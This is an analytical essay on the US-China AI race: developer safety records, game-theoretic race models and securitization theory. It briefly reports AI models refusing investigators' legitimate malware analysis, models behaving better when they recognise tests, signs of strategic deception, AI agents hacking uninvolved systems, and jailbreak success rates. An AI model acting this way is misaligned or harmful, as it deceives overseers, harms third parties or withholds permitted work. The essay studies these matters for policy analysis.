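Any government or company can easily call itself responsible. The practices below give outsiders firmer evidence. One of them concerns model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who obtains them can run the model.

| Practice | What an outsider could look for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Dated results from tests for dangerous abilities | The model may recognise a test and behave better |
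| Published risk reports | A written argument that others can criticise | The company chooses what to leave out |
| Security of model weights | Known thefts, and the results of staged break-ins | A good thief leaves no trace |
| Incident disclosure | Prompt accounts of what went wrong | Open companies look worse than secretive ones |
| Outside access | Evaluators who see internal data and publish freely | The company may choose the evaluators |
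| Binding law | Cases where a regulator stopped or punished someone | The law may be about something else |
| Willingness to stop | Delays that cost the company money | The delay may have a commercial cause |

A practice is evidence of care only to the extent that careless developers avoid it. Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless. If 80% of careful developers publish risk reports and 40% of careless ones do, a published report raises the observer's confidence that the developer is careful from 50% to 67%. If every developer calls itself responsible, the claim leaves that confidence at 50%.

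### American and Chinese safety records

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies for the institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first with 2.66, on a scale where a B is worth 3, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. The Chinese company DeepSeek got an F, but so did the French company Mistral and Elon Musk's American company xAI. Alibaba, which is also Chinese, got a higher grade than xAI. Nationality had been a better guide to the results in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), where every American company scored above both of the Chinese ones.

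The grades partly measure openness. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers relied largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures. The institute also sent a survey, which Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer. A very careful company that published nothing would do badly. On existential safety, the category closest to the worry behind the accident argument, no company scored above a D+ and six of the nine got an F.

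Tests of the models themselves have found a much wider gap. American government researchers tried standard jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safety controls, on DeepSeek's R1-0528. It gave harmful responses 94% of the time, against 8% for comparable American systems, according to *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an article in *Foreign Affairs*. The DeepSeek model also accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. A difference that large is hard to dismiss, even though the testers work for one of the two competitors and the model dates from May 2025.

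These tests mostly measure misuse, though. They show that a criminal would get more help from DeepSeek's model, while the accident argument is about systems that do harm nobody intended. A company that neglects misuse may well neglect accidents too, but the tests are only indirect evidence of that. Refusing more requests is also not always safer. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the platform's investigators first turned to commercial American models, which refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so they used a Chinese model instead, as Hall recounts in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched an index in *Toward a safer future* (2026) that allows for this by scoring models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

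Chinese researchers have also looked for the larger dangers. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab assessed 18 large language models in seven areas of risk. The *Foreign Affairs* article reports that the lab found biological and chemical risks in most of the models, and signs that several would engage in strategic deception. American developers had reached similar conclusions. The assessment counts against the claim that Beijing's institutions ignore such risks. It also supports the view that the technology is hazardous whoever builds it.

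China's rules have mainly served what Beijing calls content security, keeping AI systems from producing politically unwelcome material, but this is slowly changing. A framework that Chinese authorities published in September 2025 covers AI help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and AI systems that copy themselves beyond human control. But *America and China Can Make AI Safer* concludes that policy still lags behind talk about risk, and that China lacks the technical means to measure catastrophic risks. The article also describes a scandal that did lead to law. After the scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had secretly edited the genes of newborn twins, the government punished him, outlawed unauthorised editing of this kind and began to require central approval for human gene-editing research.

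American rules are patchy as well. California has an AI safety law, SB 53, but in October 2026 people in Washington were still arguing over drafts of a federal one. Federal officials have nonetheless held up releases. They had OpenAI limit its first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners so they could assess it, and before that they had Anthropic restrict two models because of their hacking abilities, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks report in *AISN #77* (2026). Neither companies nor the Chinese government can count on a future administration to do the same.

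American companies are clearly ahead in giving outside evaluators access. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The study, published as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, examined the danger that AI agents inside the companies might escape their developers' control. No Chinese company took part.

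Disclosure is harder to compare, because a country where companies admit their accidents will seem to have more of them. American companies also do not always describe their accidents well. Anthropic wrote to Congress about incidents in which its model Claude had hacked into the systems of uninvolved people, and said the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". It later backed away from the letter. Anthropic was blaming circumstances for its own accidents, as the research on attribution would predict, and an American official might have been less willing to accept the same explanation from DeepSeek.

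### Open models

Chinese companies have embraced open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese open-weight models, according to a Mozilla report that Hall cites. A developer that releases a model's weights can no longer withdraw the model or repair its safeguards, so open release is the clearest practical difference between the two countries' leading developers.

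The Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party argued against these models in a joint report that November. An American developer had said that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete tools for breaking into computer systems without human help. It did so about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that its makers had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairmen wrote that anyone could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also cited press accounts of an attacker who used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to break into several of South Korea's largest banks that autumn.

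If these accounts are right, Chinese developers are taking a risk with other people's security that Anthropic declined to take. But the chairmen do not object to open release as such. One of their main complaints is that the United States has no competitive open-weight model, and their first group of recommendations is to build one. Users could strip the safeguards from an American open model just as cheaply. The difference would be who made the model and who depended on whom. That is a reason to want American models in the world, but it has little to do with which side is more careful.

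Withholding models may also achieve less than it seems to. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere from getting similar abilities. He was uneasy about leaving the strongest systems to a few companies, too.

The chairmen also accuse major Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models and copy their abilities. That may be theft, but the copying also makes it more plausible that an accident in China could expose a flaw in American models.

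### How much can a careful developer prove?

Anthropic is probably the best test of this, since it stresses safety and leads most categories of the Future of Life Institute's index. In August 2026 it published a *Risk Report* (2026) on its own models, much of it about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argued that severe hidden misalignment across many situations was very unlikely, but listed ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believed. It had raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company also admitted that a filter against chemical and biological misuse had a gap for eleven months before it noticed.

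In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

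This is weak support for premise 2. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe is safe even in careless hands, so the finding is little help in comparing Anthropic with DeepSeek. It also stops applying as models improve, and the accident argument is about stronger future models. The review does count in Anthropic's favour in another way, because the company had the right to veto or redact it and did neither, although the conclusions were unflattering.

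Anthropic then gave METR much wider access for a study of how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In a race, some of the best evidence that a developer is careful is also useful to its competitors, so a reader in Beijing will see METR's conclusions without much of the evidence for them. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again found the risk low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

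Better access would solve only part of the problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on them. A Chinese developer that sincerely wanted to prove it was careful would face the same difficulty.

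The evidence on willingness to stop is mixed. Cotra notes that after a series of misalignment incidents in 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety, which presumably put them at some disadvantage. But Anthropic also dropped its earlier commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses this and other complaints by the company's critic Nathan Calvin, including that Anthropic commented "you can't do safety from second place". In November, ABC News's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year before.

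Amodei replied to Calvin that the policy needed flexibility, and that Anthropic's efforts to raise standards across the industry work far better if the company is at the frontier. He listed costly choices the company had made for safety, including strict biological safeguards and a delay to its Mythos model. Mowshowitz accepts that these were expensive, though he thinks other considerations forced some of them. Amodei's reply makes sense if one accepts the responsible-leader argument. But a developer that believes it does much more for safety from the frontier always has a reason not to stop, and willingness to stop was one of the things that would have shown it was careful.

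### The same argument in Beijing

An official in Beijing who wanted to race could cite evidence of her own that the Americans are reckless, and conclude that China must win. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face were American. The American company best known for safety has withdrawn its promise to stop. The White House's AI plan refers to global dominance in its opening, whereas China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI plan, mentions neither superintelligence nor artificial general intelligence, as Transformer reports in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

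The symmetry objection is that each side can call itself responsible and make the same argument, so a neutral observer, such as a minister in Jakarta, cannot use the argument to decide which side should win. If both sides act on the argument, they race each other, each believing that it is preventing a disaster. Xiao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, warns in *Beyond the AI Race* that distrust also leads officials to misread the evidence, taking the other side's precautions for strategic moves and its technical failures for deliberate acts.

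The reply is that both sides can make the same claim without being equally responsible. Two airlines can both advertise their safety while one has ten times as many crashes as the other. The minister in Jakarta can look beyond what Washington and Beijing say about themselves, and some of what she finds will favour the Americans. Independent evaluators get access to American companies and publish criticism of them. American officials also sue American companies. Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026) mentions that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over alleged harm to minors.

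I think the reply succeeds against the strongest form of the objection, which would make all such comparisons worthless.

It is less useful to someone whose argument depends on premise 2. Airline statistics draw on millions of flights, and advanced AI has no comparable record. Transparency makes American carelessness easier to find but doesn't show that there is less of it. Companies build AI systems, rather than countries, so if the United States wins, the relevant safety record is that of whichever American company arrives first, which could be Anthropic or xAI.

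### Safer, or better to have in power?

Many people who say the United States is more responsible mean that they would rather live under its power. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, worked to keep the American lead so that AI would "work for us rather than against us" (Sullivan, 2026). In the same essay, *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, he calls it deeply irresponsible for the two countries to race ahead without talking to each other about the dangers.

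A company can be careful about keeping its models under control and less careful about how they are used. Krishan (2026) writes in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that the reviewers who ranked Anthropic first for safety also criticised it for "questionable military engagements". These included a reported link to an attack on a school in Iran that killed around 120 girls. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system, and that even such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines, because a human kept the final decision. His answer has no bearing on whether Anthropic can keep a model under control.

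Merging the two questions can lead to a mistake about what an accident changes. Score a good outcome as 0 and a disaster as 100. Suppose an American official scores a world run by the rival at 40 even if its AI works perfectly, and a world run by her own side at 5. With the accident risks from the earlier worked example, which rise from 10.4% to 18.2% for our side and from 18.2% to 28.4% for the rival, the expected harm is:

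| | Before the accident | After the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Our side arrives first | 14.9 | 22.2 |
| The rival arrives first | 50.9 | 57.0 |
| Difference | 36.0 | 34.8 |

She has a strong reason to want to win, but the rival's accident has weakened it slightly. Disaster is now more likely whoever wins, and after a disaster it matters less who was in charge. For a colleague who cares only about accidents, the difference grows from 7.8 points to 10.2. So the official who talks most about dictatorship may have the least reason to hurry because of the blackout.

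### Who gains from the race story?

Some critics think the talk of responsibility is mostly a sales technique. The AI policy publication Transformer has collected examples. Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing a California bill that would have required safety testing, on the grounds that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had won a $249 million defence contract, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the AI war.

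A person can profit from a claim and still be right. A British aircraft maker in 1938 had a financial reason to warn about German rearmament, but the warning would have been correct. Transformer grants that some advocates are sincere. It also discloses that its main funder once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic, so hardly anyone in this dispute is free of connections. The political money doesn't all favour speed, either. Leading the Future, a fund that began with more than $100 million to oppose AI regulation, reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. Hashim and Irwin describe funds that support AI safety as a major force in the midterm elections.

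Companies also use the race to argue for opposite policies, depending on their interests. Anthropic says that America will win by denying China advanced chips, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Since a company can use the race to justify nearly any policy, its claim that China is reckless should count for little if it would have made the claim whether or not it was true. A company's support for a policy that costs it money deserves more weight, as with Anthropic's refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies.

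The story may also affect how careful the rival is. When the White House published its AI plan in July 2025, the China scholar Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai. A Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

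## What do models of technology races predict when one side comes to distrust the other?

Reactions like the one the Chinese participant described matter to premises 4 and 5, that racing makes us more likely to arrive first and that it does not destroy our carefulness, because both depend on how the other side responds. Game theorists have modeled that response. The models are very simplified and their numbers are invented, but they show which assumptions the two premises require.

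### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

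A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much worse the team considers a rival's win than its own. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given the others' choices.

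Suppose our capability is 0.7, the rival's is 0.5 and both sides know it. Our lead is 0.2, measured in capability rather than months. To overtake us, the rival must set its safety more than 0.2 below ours. If we take complete precautions, the rival could win with a safety level just under 0.8, and winning that way is worth about 0.8 to it. If enmity is 0.2, letting us win is also worth 0.8 to it, so it gains nothing by lowering its safety.

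If enmity rises to 0.8, letting us win safely is worth only 0.2 to the rival, so it would rather cut corners and beat us. To remove its gain from overtaking us, we have to lower our own safety to 0.25. The rival could then win only by cutting its safety to 0.05, which is worth 0.05 to it, the same as letting us win. The lead that allowed complete safety at low enmity now leaves a 75% risk of disaster.

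When both teams' capabilities are known, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues also analyze cases where the teams know less. The table gives their formulas for two teams and the average risk of disaster when µ is 1.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Risk at enmity 0.2 | Risk at enmity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ ÷ 2*e* | 0% | 37.5% |
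| Only its own capability, *x* | *x* ÷ (1 + *e*) | 44% | 63% |
| Both capabilities | lead ÷ *e* | 19% | 59% |

Risk rises with enmity in every row. The case in the middle row is dangerous even at low enmity, because a team that knows it is weak also knows it can win only by skimping on safety.

The model gives premise 4 only limited support. In all three cases the more capable team wins, just as it would have if everyone had taken complete precautions. Suppose enmity is 0.8 and nobody knows anyone's capability. If both teams take complete precautions, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.6. If only one team cuts its safety to 0.85, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 64% and its expected payoff rises to just under 0.62. So premise 4 is true for a team whose rival doesn't respond. But the rival has the same reason to cut safety, which gives the first team a reason to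 cut again. Both end up at a safety level of 0.625, where each still wins half the time but has an expected payoff of only 0.375. The table of invented risks, in which racing looked slightly safer after an accident, assumed that the rival would not speed up in response, but in this model the rival always does.

### Luck, waiting and falling behind

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the smallest advantage settles the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Two states still trade safety against performance, but being ahead only makes a state more likely to win. How much more likely depends on the race's "decisiveness". A performance lead of 0.2 gives a state a 55% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 73% when it is 5, and 98% when it is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because sacrificing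 safety does more to raise a state's chance of winning.

Two of Emery-Xu and colleagues' extensions bear on premise 5. In one, states differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, and democracies are assumed to mind disasters more than autocracies do. In this model, a democracy racing against a corner-cutting autocracy chooses a lower level of safety than it would against another democracy. This is nearly the reverse of premise 5, in the same situation that the accident argument describes.

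In the other extension, the loser of the race can also cause a disaster, for instance by testing its own system before the race is over. Both sides then take fewer precautions, because a side's own precautions protect it less when the other side might cause a disaster anyway.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which states can deploy a technology before they have learned how to make it safe. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait and perhaps learn more. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely. A disaster harms both sides and ends the game, and by assumption both sides think a disaster is worse than losing.

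The most dangerous competitor in this model is often a frustrated laggard, a state that is behind but capable enough to win if it gambles. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who is too far back to win fairly but close enough to win by cutting across the field. A runner who is hopelessly behind gives up, and two runners who are neck and neck may both run fairly. The world is therefore safer if the laggard catches up when enmity is high and the laggard is capable, but safer if it stays behind when enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak.

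This model also contains something close to the accident argument. A state may deploy a risky system early to stop its rival from deploying a riskier one, as well as to win. That can be rational for the state, and it is one way a reckless laggard induces a more cautious leader to take risks.

### What an accident changes

None of these models includes an accident partway through the race, so we can only compare races that start from different inputs. The South Asian blackout could change at least three of those inputs.

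Enmity might rise, and in all three models this either lowers safety or has no effect on it. The effect depends on whose enmity rises. Armstrong and colleagues give both teams the same amount, but when both teams' capabilities are known, only the follower's enmity affects the result, because the leader has to be just fast enough to make overtaking unattractive. In that model, if the United States is ahead, American anger at China would make the leading American team less careful only if China became more hostile in return. If the United States is behind, American anger would make the leading Chinese team cut corners. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, luck also affects who wins, so the leader might lose and its own enmity matters too.

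Enmity makes us want to win even if the rival's AI would work safely. Fear that the AI will fail has a similar effect. Suppose enmity is 0.2, so losing to a perfectly safe rival is worth 0.8 to us. If the blackout convinces us that the rival's next system has a 50% chance of causing a disaster, losing is worth only 0.4, the same as losing to a perfectly safe rival when enmity is 0.6. But if enmity was already 1, losing was worth nothing before the blackout, so the blackout doesn't change its value.

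The second change, in which both sides come to think the technology is more dangerous, may instead lead them to hold back. In one numerical example from Stafford and colleagues, enmity is 0.3 and one side is ahead. If the most powerful version carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster each time a state deploys it, both sides deploy it at once. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard may wait. Above 20%, both sides may hold off deploying anything while one of them is behind. An accident that raised both governments' estimate of the risk from 16% to 21% could therefore stop both from deploying.

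That happens only if both governments draw the lesson. The greater the enmity between them, the greater the danger needed to produce restraint, so an accident that frightened both sides but also made them hate each other more might not change their behaviour. If engineers responding to the blackout found a partial fix that brought the risk back down to 16%, both sides could become willing to deploy the most powerful version again, and the overall danger could rise. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation.

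The third change is in what each side knows about the other. Before the blackout, Washington might have had only a vague idea of what Chinese systems could do. It would learn a good deal from an inquiry into software that ran the grids of several countries. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states compete less when they discover they are far apart in capability, but cut safety drastically when they discover they are close. In their simulations with high enmity, open information is safer than secrecy when decisiveness is low and more dangerous when it is above about 6. They expect decisiveness to be low early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, and to rise as the goal gets closer.

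The theorists illustrate both halves with examples from the Cold War. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States learned that it was a close second, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a satellite project that he had allowed to drift. The missile race went differently because the size of the Soviet arsenal was secret. The US Air Force believed that the Soviets might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and had found out that the Soviets had 4. On this reasoning, an accident that showed a rival to be much weaker than people had feared could calm a race that secrecy had made worse. The theorists chose these cases to fit their argument, so the cases don't test it.

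The models leave out some of what matters most after an accident. In Armstrong's and Stafford's models, a disaster ends the game, so no one can learn from it. Knowledge in Stafford's model grows at a fixed rate that mishaps do not affect. No state in any of the models has to guess whether its rival is careless or the technology is hazardous, and none can become more careful after causing an accident that kills thirty thousand people. States also cannot sign treaties, and Emery-Xu and colleagues leave races in which agreements are possible to later work. The models can therefore show the direction of each change's effect, but not how large the changes would be or which would outweigh the others.

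### Does racing defeat itself?

Some critics think the case for racing fails even if its assumptions are accepted. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant two assumptions that people who favour a race usually make, and ask what follows from them. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

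If the advantage is decisive, a nuclear-armed rival that sees it coming has reason to attack the data centres first. If the rival can steal the system instead, the lead disappears. A system that can defeat any army is also the most dangerous kind to lose control of, and it would probably have to improve too fast for methods of control to keep up. Even if the builders keep control, a handful of people would hold enough power to overthrow their own democracy. On these assumptions, the winner could easily be worse off than if nobody had raced.

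Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In their illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a side should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine. A side could lose a lot of trust in its rival after a blackout and still put the chance above that threshold.

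Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same kind of game in steps. They start from the payoffs that someone who favours racing might accept and revise them as their argument proceeds. These are the payoffs to us:

| | Neither side races | Only we race | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Add the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubt that winning brings domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
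| Add the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

As before, only the order of the numbers matters. The second row makes a two-sided race more dangerous, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, so each side's best choice is still to race. That changes in the last two rows, where racing alone no longer looks better than joint restraint. Someone who is sure that the winner will dominate the world, and who sees little to gain from working with Beijing, can therefore accept everything the critics say about danger and still want to race.

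Their argument against premise 5 is more concrete. If racing doubles the speed of development, developers have half as long to study each generation of AI, or to use it for safety work, before the next one replaces it. People who favour racing sometimes reply that safety research needs the newest models, so slowing down would also slow safety research. That reply has some merit, but developers would still have less time with each generation. Much safety work also consists of finding out whether a system is too dangerous to use, which does little good if the pressure to compete keeps the developer from stopping.

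The self-defeat argument has a gap, which both papers more or less point to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do if the rival will race whatever happens. They think this case is unrealistic because holding back makes the rival less likely to race. The second official in Washington would say that she faces exactly such a rival.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of a state that races despite knowing the danger. The United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, but that if it abstains, there is a 20% chance that China will build it. It regards Chinese dominance as no better than losing control, so it takes the smaller risk and builds. They use this example to show why a state might gamble with everyone's survival, but argue that the gamble is no longer attractive once each side can trust the other to abstain.

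The example also tests the accident argument. Since this government thinks a Chinese victory would be a catastrophe whether or not China is careful, a Chinese accident doesn't change the 20% unless it changes the chance that China will finish. But the accident may well raise the 10%, and if that figure rises above 20%, the United States should stop.

### Can a lead be spent on safety?

Aschenbrenner gives the usual reply, that a country with a large enough lead can "cash in" some of it to get safety right (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

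The models support this reply. When both sides' capabilities are known, a larger lead brings more safety, and a lead at least as large as enmity brings complete safety. So premise 5 can be true of a side that is far enough ahead. But safety improves only if the lead grows proportionally faster than enmity. If our racing doubled our lead from 0.2 to 0.4 and the rival's enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, our safety level would stay at 0.5. A state that gains its lead in ways that frighten its rival may have no room for extra caution. The chip controls Amodei prefers avoid the direct risks of hurrying, but they could still increase enmity, since Beijing could see them as hostile too.

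Stafford and colleagues add that a lead helps only if the laggard is so far behind that gambling is pointless. A lead that leaves the laggard desperate but still capable is worse than no lead. They do not advise anyone to widen or close the gap between great powers, and think that reducing enmity or discouraging both sides from deploying may be more effective.

The leader must also be able to keep its lead. According to Katzke and Futerman, a rival that knows it is about to lose may steal the technology or attack. It would probably hold back only if it thought it could still win, but then the race would be close and would leave no spare time for safety. I think they overstate this, because a government may not be sure that it is losing, even when it is far behind, or may be unwilling to start a war over it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would readily attack a nuclear power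 to stop research that looked harmless. Still, Washington can slow down in the model because it can prove that it is ahead, and the better it can prove this, the more reason it gives Beijing to interfere.

Last, the leader has to be willing to use its lead to take precautions. In the models, a state does so whenever its lead is large enough, but real governments have other uses for a lead. The Rendall paper points out that the Trump administration, despite its talk of dominance, has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Its scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they pressed on partly because they feared a German bomb. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany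 would lose.

### Company rules that depend on competitors

AI companies have written something like the models' predictions into their safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

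The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar provision. If a competitor was passing a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because its contribution to the total risk would then be small. It would also acknowledge how much risk AI systems posed, including its own, and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic has since gone further and dropped its commitment to stop unilaterally.

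These clauses resemble the extended model in which the loser of a race can also cause a disaster. Each side's precautions achieve less when the other side takes none, so each takes fewer. OpenAI's conditions are an attempt to limit this reduction in precautions. In the simple model, a follower undercuts the leader's safety to overtake it. A company rules out that move by promising always to stay more protective than the competitor it is reacting to, provided that it keeps the promise and outsiders can check it.

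The reasoning behind the clauses suits misuse better than accidents. If a terrorist can already get help with a pathogen from a competitor's model, refusing him the same help may prevent very little. But a second system that escapes its developer's control adds a danger of its own. Suppose a competitor's system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by accident and ours has a 1% chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 11%. If we relax until our system is as risky as theirs, that chance rises to 19%.

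A rival's accident could therefore be a poor reason to use such a clause. The blackout might well meet OpenAI's condition by showing that a competitor had released a high-risk system without adequate safeguards. But if it also showed that such systems are harder to control than OpenAI had thought, the company would have a weaker case that loosening its own safeguards would add little to the overall risk.

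## Does an AI disaster become a national threat or a threat to everyone?

In the race models, an accident makes matters worse if it raises enmity, but may help if it frightens both sides away from the technology. After a real accident, most people would learn about it from politicians and officials, who could describe it as something China did or as something AI did. The political scientist Nathan Sears used securitization theory, which is about how such descriptions win acceptance, to study why governments so often fail to protect humanity as a whole.

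### How an issue becomes a question of survival

Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the theory its standard form in their 1998 book *Security*. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), someone with authority claims that something valued, the "referent object", faces an immediate threat to its existence. If the relevant audience accepts the claim, the speaker can take emergency measures that normal politics would rule out.

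President George W. Bush's case for invading Iraq had all of these parts. Bush was the speaker, the United States was the referent object, the threat was a stock of weapons of mass destruction ready for use, and the exceptional measure was war. Balzacq (2015) counts this as a success because Bush persuaded most Americans that the weapons existed. They turned out not to exist, so a claim can succeed without being true. If the audience rejects a claim, even a true one, the speaker has made only a "securitising move", according to E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*.

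Futerman, who wrote *The Manhattan Trap* with Katzke, gives an example of how a country's response may depend little on the number of deaths. Suppose one country builds a coal power station near its border, and the smoke kills ten people a year on the other side. Nobody expects the neighbour to bomb the power station. If the first country instead fires a missile that kills five people, the neighbour may well bomb the launch site. The South Asian blackout falls between the two cases, because a foreign company's machine killed thirty thousand people without anyone firing a weapon.

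In macrosecuritization, the thing to be protected is humanity or another group larger than one nation. *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) introduced the term and explained why securitization usually happens at the level of states. States can easily present each other as threats, but it is hard to find an audience for a claim about the whole world. An American president can ask Congress for emergency powers to protect Americans, but humanity has no equivalent office or parliament.

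### Two stories about one blackout

The president could tell either of two stories about the blackout:

| | "Their AI threatens our nation" | "Uncontrolled AI threatens humanity" |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in danger | Americans and their allies | Everyone, including the Chinese |
| What the danger is | A reckless Chinese company and the state behind it | AI systems that nobody fully controls |
| Who must accept the story | Congress and American voters | Both governments, and probably others |
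| What it justifies | Tighter chip controls, a ban on Chinese AI, a secret crash programme | A joint inquiry, a halt to similar systems, limits on AI development with inspectors to check them |

Some measures, such as requiring every power grid to keep manual controls, make sense whether the disaster is presented as a national threat or a threat to everyone. The president could also present it as neither. Regulators might treat the grid software as a defective product and order a recall, as they would with a faulty aircraft part, without anyone declaring an emergency.

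People can tell either story whether they blame the accident on a reckless company or on a hazardous technology. An official who thinks the technology is hazardous could still tell the national story, since a hazardous technology in Chinese hands might threaten the United States. If she blames the company, she could tell the humanity story, because a reckless developer in any country could endanger everyone. The accident argument combines recklessness with the national story. Proof that the company had been careful would therefore refute premise 1, but some people would probably still see China as the threat.

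### Why great powers fail to protect humanity

In a dissertation finished shortly before he died in March 2023, Sears examined why states fail to act against threats to human survival. He looked at ten attempts to get governments to treat something as a danger to humanity. They concerned the control of atomic energy, nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, the ozone hole, nuclear winter, global warming, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, AI, the climate emergency and biodiversity loss. He studied three in detail: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014 onwards.

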